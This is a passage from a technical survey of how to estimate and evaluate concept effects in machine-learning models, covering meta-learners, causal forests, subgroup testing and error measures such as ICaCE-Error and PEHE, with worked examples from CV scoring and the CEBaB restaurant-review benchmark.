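Suppose an auditor records two features of each CV, A and B, coded as +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. If the effect of a career break is 0.3 · A · B, splitting the CVs by A alone or B alone gives two groups that each have an average effect of zero. Splitting by both gives four groups with effects of +0.3 or −0.3.

Now suppose the effect is 0.3 · H, where H is a property that the auditor did not record. Within each of the four groups, H is +1 for half of the CVs and −1 for the other half. Every subgroup that the auditor can form from A and B then has an average effect of zero, although a career break raises or lowers every CV's score by 0.3. The auditor has no other feature to divide the four groups by, so the data can't support finer averages.

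Such an average is still the best available guess about an individual, as Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show. Let D be the effect on one input with features x, τ(x) the conditional effect, and g any guess based on x. The expected squared error of the guess is

E[(D − g)² | x] = E[(D − τ(x))² | x] + (τ(x) − g)²

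The guess affects only the last term, which is zero when g = τ(x). The other term is the variation of the effects within the group, and no estimator that uses only x can reduce it. In the example with H, the best guess for every CV is zero, which is always wrong by 0.3.

### One model or two

An auditor who has both versions of each input can estimate a conditional effect simply by averaging the measured effects over the inputs that share the features, or by fitting a regression that predicts the effects from the features. Noise from the edits averages out if it is unrelated to the features. Without edited inputs, the auditor has to compare different inputs, much as a medical trial compares different patients.

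Künzel and colleagues describe two basic ways to do this. The T-learner, named after the two models it uses, works as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the output from the features, using only inputs without the concept.
2. Fit another model in the same way, using only inputs with the concept.
3. Give a new input's features to both models and subtract the first prediction from the second.

The S-learner uses a single model:

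1. Fit one model to all the inputs, with the concept as an additional feature.
2. Predict the output for a new input with the concept present and with it absent, leaving the other features unchanged, and subtract.

Both methods assume that no unrecorded property influences both the concept and the output. If CVs with career breaks also tend to contain more typing errors, and the auditor has not recorded these errors, both methods will count the errors' effect as part of the career break's effect.

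The S-learner's weakness is that its model may not use the concept. A decision tree, for example, splits the data on the features that best predict the output, so it may never split on the concept. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) mentions this limitation. Künzel and colleagues found it in data from a trial in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The average effect among the 501 participants was 0.22 on a tolerance scale, with a standard error of 0.072. An S-learner built from decision trees gave a much lower average, and almost none of its conditional effects differed significantly from zero. Its trees split mostly on the participants' other characteristics, which predicted tolerance better than the conversation did.

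The T-learner has the opposite weakness of finding variation that does not exist. In an example from Künzel and colleagues, a treatment adds exactly 1 to everyone's outcome. The data include many untreated individuals but only ten treated ones, and the untreated outcomes jump at two values of a feature. The model for the untreated group captures these jumps, while the model for the treated group is a straight line because ten observations are too few to fit anything more complex. Subtracting one model from the other therefore gives an estimated effect that jumps at the same two values.

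With enough data, the choice between the S-learner and the T-learner can make little difference. In an experiment where 38,218 registered voters received voting records by mail and 191,243 others served as a control group, the two learners' estimates had a correlation of 0.99. In simulations, the S-learner did well when most effects were zero, and the T-learner did well when the treated and untreated groups had little in common.

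Künzel and colleagues also propose an X-learner, which predicts each individual's missing outcome using the model for the other group. It then fits a regression to the differences between the observed and predicted outcomes, treating them as measured effects. In the canvassing trial, its estimates were less spread out than the T-learner's. No learner was best in every simulation.

### Causal forests

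A decision tree sorts inputs into small groups, called leaves, through a series of questions about their features. A causal forest is a large collection of trees whose questions aim to separate inputs with different effects. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, set out how it estimates the effect for a new input:

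1. In each tree, find the leaf that the new input falls into. If the leaf contains n training inputs, each of them gets a weight of 1/n, and all other training inputs get zero.
2. Average the weights over all the trees.
3. Using these weights, divide the covariance between the concept and the output by the variance of the concept.

For example, suppose a forest has three trees, and a training CV falls in the same leaf as the new CV in two of them. If those leaves contain 10 and 20 training CVs, its weight is (1/10 + 1/20 + 0)/3 = 0.05. CVs that resemble the new one in ways that matter for the effect therefore get more weight.

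For a yes-or-no concept, step 3 gives the difference between two weighted means. Suppose CVs with a career break have 40% of the weight and a mean score of 0.45, and CVs without one have 60% of the weight and a mean score of 0.60. The variance is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 and the covariance is 0.24 · (−0.15) = −0.036, so the estimated effect is −0.036 / 0.24 = −0.15.

Before growing its trees, a causal forest usually subtracts from the concept and the output whatever the other features predict, to remove confounding. The trees are also usually "honest", which means that each one uses one part of its data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. A chance pattern that led to a split therefore doesn't also inflate the estimate.

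Künzel and colleagues note that all three methods can use trees but differ in where the trees split on the treatment. A T-learner splits on it at the top, a causal forest splits on it just before the leaves, and an S-learner may split on it at any level or not at all. Their evidence on T-learners and causal forests comes from simulations and from trials of treatments. Of the three methods, Abraham and colleagues tried only the S-learner on concept effects.

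### A logistic S-learner with and without interaction

Abraham and colleagues' S-learner is a logistic regression that predicts a classifier's output from the labels of all the concepts in a review. Without interaction terms, such a regression with two classes has the form

logit(p) = a + b · C + g₁ · X₁ + g₂ · X₂ + …

where C is the concept of interest and the Xs are the others. Changing C from 0 to 1 adds b to the logit, whatever the values of the Xs. The predicted effects on the probability can differ only because the inputs start from different probabilities, and they all have the same sign.

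In an invented example, a model accepts or rejects applicants for research jobs and office jobs. The concept is a postgraduate degree, which raises the chance of acceptance for research jobs but slightly lowers it for office jobs. The four combinations of degree and job are equally common. The table shows the average acceptance probabilities and the effects that each version of the S-learner predicts.

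| Job | No degree | Degree | True effect | S-learner without interaction | S-learner with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Office | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.87 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

Without an interaction term, the regression predicts a probability of 0.50 without the degree and 0.80 with it for research jobs, and 0.80 and 0.94 for office jobs. The degree multiplies the odds by 4 for both groups, which adds 1.39 to the logit. The predicted effect is smaller for office jobs only because their starting probability is higher. The S-learner's estimate of the average effect is exactly right, but its estimates for both groups are wrong, and one has the wrong sign.

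The interaction version adds a term d · C · J, where J is 1 for research jobs and 0 for office jobs. The degree then shifts the logit by b + d · J. The fitted values are b = −0.54 and d = 3.14, so the degree subtracts 0.54 from the logit for office jobs and adds 2.60 for research jobs. With these values, the model reproduces all four probabilities.

Each review in CEBaB, the benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, is labeled positive, negative or unknown for food, service, ambiance and noise. The last three labels have 27 possible combinations, so an S-learner that uses only these four labels can predict at most 27 different effects for a given change in the food label. Interaction terms for every pair of concepts would add 24 coefficients per class to the existing eight. The training set with one version of each review contains 1,755 texts, or about 22 on average for each of the 81 combinations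 of the four labels, though some have fewer.

### The assumption of proportional influence

In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) explicitly assume that concepts do not interact. They suppose that a weighted sum of all the relevant concepts perfectly reproduces the model's logits. Changing a concept from c to c′ then changes the logit by (c′ − c) · β, where β is the concept's weight. They argue that this assumption can often hold approximately because concepts tend to have "proportional influences on the outcome across different scenarios", and they cite earlier explanation methods that also rely on linearity.

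Under this assumption, individual, subgroup and average effects are all equal on the logit scale. A postgraduate degree could not help in research while hurting in office work, and a concept with an average logit effect of zero would have no effect on any input. In the steering experiments described earlier, Tan and colleagues measured effects as changes in logits and found slopes that varied widely and often had opposite signs. Steering differs from editing a text, but these results give little reason to expect proportional influence in general.

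Gao and Chen focus mainly on unlabelled concepts. Suppose a review's logit is food + service, each coded as 1 if good and 0 if bad, and service is good in 80% of reviews with good food and in 20% of reviews with bad food. If the service labels are missing, a regression on food alone gives it a weight of 1 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.6 instead of 1, because the weight includes part of the effect of service, which is correlated with food.

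MCCE is meant to correct this with pseudo-concepts, which are combinations of the model's internal activations with everything predictable from the labelled concepts removed. In the example, an ideal pseudo-concept would be service − 0.2 − 0.6 · food. But pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with food, so adding them to a least-squares regression can't change food's weight. The logit equals 0.2 + 1.6 · food + 1 · pseudo-concept, so the weight of food is still 1.6 and the bias remains.

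Any advantage that MCCE has over the S-learner must therefore come from something else, probably from how Gao and Chen calculate effects. They subtract the model's actual output for the original review from the regression's predicted output after the change. Suppose the regression predicts 0.6 for the original review and 0.9 after the change, but the model's actual output for the original is 0.7. The estimated effect is then 0.2, although the regression's two predictions differ by 0.3. Pseudo-concepts bring the predictions closer to the actual outputs, so the estimated effect includes less of this prediction error. Gao and Chen describe the S-learner as a special case of MCCE without pseudo-concepts, and they tested both only on CEBaB.

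### Inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it

Whether an input already has the concept is itself a feature, and it defines two subgroups. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average effect among inputs that have the concept, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average among those that lack it:

ATT = E[ f(1) − f(0) | C = 1 ]

ATU = E[ f(1) − f(0) | C = 0 ]

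Here f(1) and f(0) are the model's outputs for the same input with and without the concept. The average effect over the whole population is the mean of the two groups' average effects, weighted by each group's share of the inputs.

In the earlier CV model, a career break changes the score by +0.3 for one type of job and −0.3 for the other. Suppose half of the CVs have a break, and the first type of job makes up 80% of those with a break and 20% of those without. The ATT is 0.8 · 0.3 − 0.2 · 0.3 = +0.18, the ATU is −0.18, and the population average is zero. An auditor who only adds breaks to CVs without them would conclude that breaks lower the score, while one who only removes existing breaks would conclude that they raise it.

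Reber and colleagues estimate both quantities for reward models and warn that the two can differ substantially from each other and from the population average. They plot all three for complexity, helpfulness, length and sentiment, and give helpfulness as an example of a large difference.

Ten randomly sampled responses, which the paper prints with their rewards, illustrate the calculation. Four were originally positive in sentiment and six were negative. With the paper's double rewriting, the effect of positive sentiment averages 0.030 for the four and 0.014 for the six, so the overall average is 0.4 · 0.030 + 0.6 · 0.014 = 0.020. The sample is far too small to show a real difference between the two groups. One response about a criminal justice degree has an effect of 0.070, more than half the total for the four positive responses.

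If a reward model scores each text separately, replacing text A with text B changes the reward by the same amount as replacing B with A, but with the opposite sign. The ATT and ATU can then differ only because the two groups of responses differ in other ways, or because the rewriting treats them differently. Reber and colleagues instead suggest that reward models may be asymmetric because human preferences often are.

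The same issue arises whenever an average covers only inputs with a certain starting value. Abraham and colleagues calculate each average effect in CEBaB from the pairs of reviews available for that change. The table below gives the results for the BERT classifier, in stars, including the change from negative to positive made both directly and by way of unknown.

| Concept | Negative to unknown | Unknown to positive | Sum | Negative to positive |
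|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The last two columns differ by up to 0.08 stars because the three averages for each concept cover different reviews. For noise, 1,145 pairs differ between negative and positive, but only 208 between negative and unknown. If all three averages covered the same reviews, the unknown version would cancel out of the sum, and the two columns would be equal apart from rounding. An average for the whole population would require all three versions of every review, including reviews whose original value is unknown.

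### Searching for subgroups

An auditor who does not know which features matter may search through many subgroups, and some will appear to have unusual effects by chance. If every subgroup has the same effect, testing 20 independent subgroups at a 5% significance level gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% probability of at least one false discovery. Ten yes-or-no features define 20 subgroups when taken one at a time and 180 when taken in pairs, so an auditor who tests all 200 should expect about ten false discoveries.

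The estimated effects of the selected subgroups are also exaggerated. If 20 subgroups have the same true average effect, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.093 on average. Bi and colleagues note that small groups are especially troublesome because their effects are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance.

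Künzel and colleagues recommend using one part of the data to find subgroups and another to estimate their effects, or running a new experiment on the subgroups found. Either way, the data used to estimate the effects played no part in choosing the subgroups, so the choice does not bias the estimates. If the auditor then tests five subgroups, a significance level of 1% for each keeps the overall risk of a false discovery at or below 5%.

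Splitting the data is harder when an algorithm forms the groups by clustering similar inputs. Bi and colleagues point out that the auditor has to transfer the clusters to the second sample, where rare ones may be missing. One alternative is selective inference, which adjusts the significance test for how the algorithm chose the groups, but it is valid only for particular algorithms and can lose statistical power. Another is data thinning, which divides each observation into approximately independent parts but relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

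Results that look convincing can fail to hold up on a separate test sample. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) applied 17 methods, including S-learners, T-learners and a causal forest, to two trials of aspirin for stroke, with about 20,000 patients each. They fitted each method to two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

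In the training data, patients for whom a logistic T-learner predicted harm from aspirin did worse with aspirin than without it, and those for whom it predicted benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the test data. More flexible methods separated the two groups even more sharply in the training data, but their patterns also disappeared in the test data, and none of the 17 methods passed the tests reliably. Chen and colleagues conclude that these results raise concerns about using such methods in precision medicine. But the methods may have failed because the effect of aspirin varies little with the features that the trials recorded.

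An auditor of a frozen model can check a subgroup more directly by editing new inputs that belong to it and comparing the measured effects with the predicted ones.

### One test for any heterogeneity

The auditor can first test whether conditional effects vary at all, instead of testing many subgroups. Lapenta, Strittmatter and Vergara Merino (2026), in *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, propose one for a small set of features that the researcher chooses. The null hypothesis is that the average effect is the same at every value of these features, though this effect can be nonzero and individual effects may still differ.

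If the hypothesis is true, the deviation of the effect from its overall average is unrelated to any function of the chosen features, such as a straight line, a curve or a threshold. The test measures departures from this pattern over a continuous family of functions and combines them into one number. It then reweights the data many times to estimate how large this number would be by chance. Machine-learning models adjust for any other features that could bias the comparison, and they need to be fitted only once.

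Lapenta and colleagues contrast this with three other approaches. The first tests whether all individual effects are identical. The other two use machine learning to give each input a score that should predict its effect. One then tests whether the effects have a linear relationship with the score, and the other tests whether groups ranked by score have different average effects. The next table applies the four null hypotheses to two examples. The first is the CV model with the unrecorded property H. In the second, the effect is X² for a recorded feature X that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a poorly chosen score is equal to X itself.

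| Null hypothesis | Effect 0.3 · H | Effect X² |
|---|---|---|
| All individual effects are identical | False | False |
| Conditional averages are identical | True | False |
| Effects have no linear relationship with the score | True | True |
| Groups ranked by score have the same average | True | True for two equal groups, false for three |

For X², two equal groups both have an average of 0.33, while three equal groups have averages of 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48. The tests that use a score can therefore miss real variation if the score or the grouping is poor.

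Testing whether a concept has the same effect on every input tells an auditor little if they have edited every input, because noise in the edits alone would make the measured effects differ. It is safer to compare average effects conditional on input features, because noise unrelated to those features doesn't make these averages differ.

Lapenta and colleagues applied their test to the effect of retirement savings plans on household assets and to the effect of tariff cuts on corruption, and detected heterogeneity in both cases. They did not apply it to concept effects. The test does not identify which groups have different effects, so an auditor who rejects the null hypothesis still has to look for them.

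### Breaking a conditional effect into parts

Patinier and colleagues address this next step with a method that divides the conditional effects from a causal forest into contributions from single features and pairs of features:

τ(x) = constant + single-feature terms + pair terms

Each single-feature term averages to zero over the population. A pair term averages to zero at every value of either feature, so it contains only variation that neither feature explains alone. For the effect 0.3 · A · B from the start of this section, the constant and both single-feature terms are zero, and the pair term is 0.3 · A · B. Splitting the CVs by one feature at a time would miss this variation, but the decomposition puts it in the pair term.

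The terms are harder to interpret when features are correlated. Patinier and colleagues give the example τ = X₁ + X₁ · X₂, where both features are normally distributed with a variance of 1. If the features are independent, X₂ has no term of its own. If their correlation is 0.5, X₂ gets a term of 0.4 · (X₂² − 1), because either feature now helps predict the product of the two. A feature's contribution therefore depends on how the features are distributed in the population as well as on how they produce the effect.

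The decomposition requires an estimate that is a simple sum over trees, but a causal forest pools the weights from all its trees before calculating an effect. Patinier and colleagues instead calculate a separate effect in each tree, decompose each tree and average the results. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the terms approach the correct ones as the amount of data grows. In practice, the method leaves out interactions among three or more features, so it would miss an effect such as 0.3 · A · B · G, where G is another independent feature coded as +1 or −1.

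Their experiments concern treatments, but the decomposition is not specific to treatments. An auditor who has measured effects by editing inputs could fit an ordinary collection of regression trees to those effects and decompose the trees' predictions directly, without a causal forest.

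## What does an error score on single inputs measure?

An explanation method predicts concept effects, usually without seeing the counterfactual input. Researchers judge its predictions against reference effects, which they measure by running the model on the original and counterfactual versions of each input. The result can depend on whether they compare the effects input by input or only on average.

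### Individual error and average error

Abraham and colleagues define an error for each comparison:

ICaCE-Error = (1/n) · Σ Dist(dᵢ, gᵢ)

CaCE-Error = Dist(d̄, ḡ)

Here dᵢ is the reference effect for input i, gᵢ is the effect the method predicts, and d̄ and ḡ are their averages over the n inputs. Dist is a distance measure, such as the absolute difference for a single score.

In the earlier model, a career break changes the scores of four CVs by +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3. A method that predicts zero for each CV has a CaCE-Error of 0 and an ICaCE-Error of 0.3. A method that predicts +0.4, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2 has an error of 0.1 on both measures. The second method is more accurate for every CV, even though its estimate of the average effect is worse.

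For squared error on a single score, a simple formula connects the two errors. Let eᵢ = dᵢ − gᵢ be the error on input i and ē the average of these errors, which equals d̄ − ḡ. Writing eᵢ as ē + (eᵢ − ē), squaring it and averaging over inputs gives

mean of eᵢ² = ē² + 2ē · mean of (eᵢ − ē) + mean of (eᵢ − ē)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the errors, so

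individual error = (d̄ − ḡ)² + Var(d − g)

The first term is the squared CaCE-Error. The variance equals Var(d) + Var(g) − 2 · Cov(d, g), so it is smaller when the predictions rise and fall with the reference effects.

### Constant predictions, varying predictions and noise

The table applies the formula to the CV model with an even split of jobs, where the variance of the effects is 0.3² = 0.09.

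| Predictions | Squared error of the average | Variance of the errors | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every CV | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| +0.3 or −0.3 at random | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ±0.3, with the right sign for 70% of each job type | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| The true effect plus 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

A method that predicts the correct average effect for every input has no error on the average, and its individual error equals the variance of the effects. This makes it a useful baseline, because a method can beat it only by capturing some of how the effects differ between inputs. CONEXP, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, also makes the same prediction for every input. It subtracts the model's mean output for texts with the old concept value from its mean output for texts with the new one. The result may differ from the true average effect, because the two sets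 of texts can also differ in other concepts.

Predictions that vary without tracking the true effects do worse than the correct constant, since Var(g) increases the error and the covariance is zero. Predictions that contain some information about the effects can also do worse. In the third row, the method gets the sign right for 70% of the CVs and the size right for all of them, but its error is still larger than the constant's 0.09. When the average is correct, predictions beat the constant only if their correlation with the reference effects exceeds half the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the reference effects. If both vary equally, the correlation must be above 0.5, which here means getting the sign right for more than 75% of the CVs. The predictions in the third row are too large given their correlation with the reference effects, and shrinking them from ±0.3 to ±0.12 would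 reduce the error to 0.076.

Reducing random variation in the predictions can lower the error even if the method gains no new information about the inputs. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) tests methods that replace the missing counterfactual text with either a language model's edit or an existing text that has the desired concept value. Averaging over ten such texts instead of using one lowered every method's average error, including that of a baseline that chose existing texts at random.

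Noise in the reference effects also raises the error. If the noise has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and is independent of the true effects and the predictions, it adds σ² to every method's expected error. In the earlier worked example, the true effects had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. A perfect method would then have an expected error of 0.0225, while a method that predicted 0.10 for every input would have one of 0.025. The difference of 0.0025 is the same as it would be without noise, but the perfect method's expected error is now only 10% lower. With about 150 inputs, the expected difference would be two standard errors from zero.

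Repeated edits would show how much of the error no method could avoid. CEBaB contains 176 cases in which crowdworkers made two edits of the same review with the same goal. Human raters usually gave the two versions overall ratings within one star of each other. An auditor could run the model under study on both versions in each pair and estimate σ² as described earlier.

The noise may not be independent of the predictions. An explanation method that makes the same unintended changes as the person who wrote the reference text can score better than one that predicts the true effects exactly. In the worked example, a method that copied all of the editor's unintended changes would have an error of zero, compared with 0.0225 for the perfect method. Toker and colleagues similarly argue that scoring against human-written counterfactuals measures how well a language model imitates human editing rather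 than how well it captures causal effects.

### Squared and unsquared error

When the effect is a vector with one entry for each class, the formula holds for each entry. Summing over the entries gives the same formula for squared L2 distance, the square of the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. But Abraham and colleagues average the unsquared distance, for which the formula doesn't hold. The ICaCE-Error still can't be smaller than the CaCE-Error when both use L2, because errors can only cancel if they are averaged before the distance is measured.

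For a single score, unsquared L2 is the absolute error. Each of the three results above then changes:

- The best constant is the median effect, which may differ from the average. In the earlier example where 95% of inputs gain 0.02 and 5% lose 0.38, predicting the average of zero gives a mean absolute error of 0.038. Predicting 0.02 gives 0.020, although it gets the average wrong.
- Random variation isn't always penalised. In the CV model, guessing +0.3 or −0.3 at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The mean is 0.3, the same as for predicting zero every time.
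- Noise adds more to the error of accurate methods. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 raises the expected error of a perfect method from 0 to 0.12. For a method that is off by 0.3 on every input, it raises the expected error only from 0.3 to about 0.303.

Noisy reference effects can therefore make good methods look much closer to poor ones on the published scale than they really are.

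### Direction and size

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. For a reference effect d and a prediction g, they are

cosine distance = 1 − (d · g) / (‖d‖ · ‖g‖)

L2 distance = ‖d − g‖

norm difference = | ‖d‖ − ‖g‖ |

d · g is the sum of the products of matching entries in d and g, and ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Norm difference compares only their sizes, while L2 depends on both direction and size.

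Suppose a concept change lowers the probability that a CV is "weak" by 0.3, leaves "qualified" unchanged and raises "outstanding" by 0.3. The reference effect is (−0.3, 0, +0.3), and its length is 0.424.

| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0, +0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0, +0.1) | 0 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| (−0.3, +0.3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.424 | 0 |
| (+0.3, 0, −0.3) | 2 | 0.849 | 0 |
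| (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The prediction (+0.3, 0, −0.3) scores perfectly on norm difference, but a user would wrongly conclude from it that the change harms an applicant whom it helps. The prediction (−0.1, 0, +0.1) scores perfectly on cosine distance but is only a third of the correct size.

The three distances are related by

L2² = (norm difference)² + 2 · ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ · (cosine distance)

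L2 distance penalises a wrong direction heavily when the reference and predicted effects are both large, and hardly at all when either is close to zero. Cosine distance gives every input equal weight regardless of effect size, so it is unstable when effects are small. Suppose the reference effect is (−0.001, 0, +0.001) and a method predicts (−0.1, 0, +0.1). The cosine distance is 0. Edit noise could easily turn the reference effect into (+0.001, 0, −0.001), which would raise the cosine distance to 2 but the L2 distance only from 0.140 to 0.143.

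With two classes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the cosine distance between nonzero estimated and true effects is always 0 or 2. The average distance is twice the share of inputs for which the method gets the sign wrong. It is therefore equivalent to a measure in *Data-Driven Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023), the share of individuals for whom an estimator predicts the correct sign. For example, a sign accuracy of 90% corresponds to a mean cosine distance of 0.2.

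Toker and colleagues average the three distances into a single score. In the example with edit noise, the jump in cosine distance alone would raise this score by 0.67, which is more than the total score of 0.31 for the prediction (−0.3, +0.3, 0) in the table. For concepts with weak effects, the combined score can therefore depend mostly on the direction of tiny changes. Reporting the three distances separately avoids this problem and lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose.

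### Order-faithfulness

Some explanation methods produce importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so the distance between those scores and the reference effects means little. Order-faithfulness, which Gat and colleagues define for average effects, requires only that a method rank concept changes correctly. A method is order-faithful if its expected score is higher for one concept change than for another exactly when the first change has the larger average effect.

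They argue that ranking concepts in the correct order of their effects is a necessary condition of faithfulness. A faithful explanation should accurately describe how the model reaches its predictions. If a method ranks gender above experience when experience has the larger effect on a hiring model, it describes the model wrongly. The condition isn't sufficient, since a method that doubles every effect keeps the order but gets the sizes wrong.

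The argument depends on what the scores are meant to represent. Suppose a certificate adds 0.1 to every score in the CV model with an even split. A method that reports mean absolute effects gives the career break 0.3 and the certificate 0.1, which is a reasonable ranking of how strongly each concept influences the model. But the average effects are 0 and 0.1, so the method violates the definition. A method must rank average effects correctly if its scores are meant to represent them, but an explanation can be faithful without doing so.

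Gat and colleagues also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximation errors average to zero. In that case, the method's expected score for each change equals the average effect, so the expected scores rank the changes correctly. But the assumption is demanding. Suppose two changes have average effects of 0.10 and 0.12, and the edits for the first also correct typing errors, which adds 0.05. The method will then estimate 0.15 for the first change and rank it above the second.

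The other half of their theorem concerns methods that use only the observed texts, concept labels and model outputs. For example, a model may give higher ratings to reviews of restaurants with good music because the music raises the rating, or because expensive restaurants may have both good music and other qualities that reviewers praise. If both explanations fit the observed data equally well, such a method will give the same ranking either way, although the true ranking may differ. Gat and colleagues show that one can always construct such a case by adding a hidden confounder, but not how often this happens in practice.

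Toker and colleagues turn the condition into a score for individual inputs. They take two concept changes to the same text, subtract one reference effect from the other, and do the same with the predictions. The score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign. In this invented example, the two changes are more education and more work experience.

| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
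|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect, education | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Reference effect, experience | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Reference difference | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Predicted effect, education | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Predicted effect, experience | −0.12 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Predicted difference | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

The signs agree for "weak" and "outstanding" but not for "qualified", so the score is 2/3. Toker and colleagues average such scores over texts and over pairs of concept changes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

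A method can do well on the average version and badly on the individual one. If it gives every CV the correct average effects of 0 for the career break and 0.1 for the certificate, it ranks the averages correctly. But it ranks the individual effects correctly only for CVs that the career break harms, so its individual score is 0.5.

Order-faithfulness can also rank methods differently from ICaCE-Error. If the reference effects are 0.10 and 0.12, a method that predicts 0.12 and 0.10 is off by only 0.02 on each but gets the order wrong, while one that predicts 0.20 and 0.24 is off by 0.10 and 0.12 but gets the order right. Like cosine distance, order-faithfulness gives a near-tie as much weight as a large difference, so noise in the reference effects can easily reverse the correct order when two effects are almost equal.

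### The error measure in treatment studies

Researchers who test estimators of treatment effects on simulated patients have long used a similar measure to ICaCE-Error. It goes by the name of precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE), although smaller values are better:

PEHE = √( (1/n) · Σ (τᵢ − gᵢ)² )

where τᵢ is the true effect for individual i. *Estimating heterogeneous survival treatment effect in observational data using machine learning* (2020) uses PEHE and notes that Jennifer Hill had used it before, in a 2011 paper on Bayesian methods for causal inference. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) leaves out the square root, which gives exactly the squared error in the formula above. For a single dataset, taking the root changes the units but not the ranking of methods.

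An estimator can have a small error on the average effect and a much larger error on individual effects. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) reports both errors on IHDP, a common benchmark with simulated outcomes. In the best of four settings, the root of the squared individual error was 0.670 on held-out data, and the error on the average effect was 0.105. Since 0.105² is about 2.5% of 0.670², nearly all of the squared individual error came from variation that the estimator did not capture. This calculation is approximate if the figures are averages over repeated simulations.

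*Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for simulated time series, uses PEHE for its main results because PEHE reflects how effects vary. The simulation runs each series with and without treatment using the same random noise, so the true individual effects are known exactly. *GeoACE* (2026) reports both PEHE and the error on the average effect, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the average.

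PEHE also depends on what counts as the true effect. For IHDP, *GeoACE* uses the difference between the expected outcomes for people with the same features, which an estimator could in principle predict exactly. For Twins, a dataset of paired births, it uses the difference between two actual yes-or-no outcomes, so each effect is −1, 0 or 1. If 5% of the effects were +1 and 5% were −1, and no recorded feature predicted which, the lowest achievable PEHE would be about 0.32. ICaCE-Error has the same kind of minimum for methods that use only concept labels.

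### Errors within subgroups

Errors on different inputs don't cancel in ICaCE-Error, but it is still an average, so it can be low even when a method fails for a whole group of inputs. Suppose 90% of CVs are for a type of job where a career break raises the score by 0.3, and 10% are for a type where it lowers the score by 0.3. A method that predicts +0.3 for every CV has an average absolute error of 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06. This is only a fifth of the size of the true effects, but the method gets the sign wrong for every applicant in the smaller group. A method that predicts the correct average effect of +0.24 for every CV has a larger error of 0.108 and gets the sign wrong for the same applicants.

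The overall score also depends on how researchers weight the inputs. Gat and colleagues calculate the error separately for each of CEBaB's 24 concept changes and then average the results, so each change counts equally. CEBaB has 1,316 pairs of reviews in which food changes between negative and unknown, but only 208 in which noise does. A noise pair can therefore affect the score several times as much as a food pair. Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. One method that Toker and colleagues tested had an overall error of 0.34, but its error was 0.16 for one explained model and 0.48 for another.

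The 2020 study of survival effects groups individuals by how likely they were to receive treatment, and reports the bias and root mean squared error within each group. Researchers who score explanation methods could do the same with groups based on the original concept value, the type of text or the sign of the reference effect. Grouping by sign can mislead when the reference effects are noisy, because noise alone will put some inputs in the negative group. A perfect method would then appear to overestimate the effects in that group and underestimate those in the positive group. Grouping by features of the original input avoids this bias if the noise is unrelated to those features.

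## Which explanation methods do well when scored on single inputs?

CEBaB (2022) and LIBERTy (2026) both score explanation methods by their error on single inputs, but they rank some methods in opposite orders. On CEBaB, asking a language model to rewrite the text gave about half the error of finding an existing text with the right concept labels, but on LIBERTy, rewriting gave the larger error.

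### Early results on CEBaB

CEBaB starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them to make one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review expresses no opinion about it. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority gave the concept the value the editor intended.

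Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline, matched sampling:

- Matched sampling looks for another review with the concept labels that the counterfactual should have, and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review.
- The S-Learner predicts the output from the concept labels before and after the change, and subtracts.
- CONEXP compares the mean outputs for reviews with the old and new values.
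- TCAV measures how fast each class's score changes along the concept's direction in the activations.
- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for the model's performance among the concepts.
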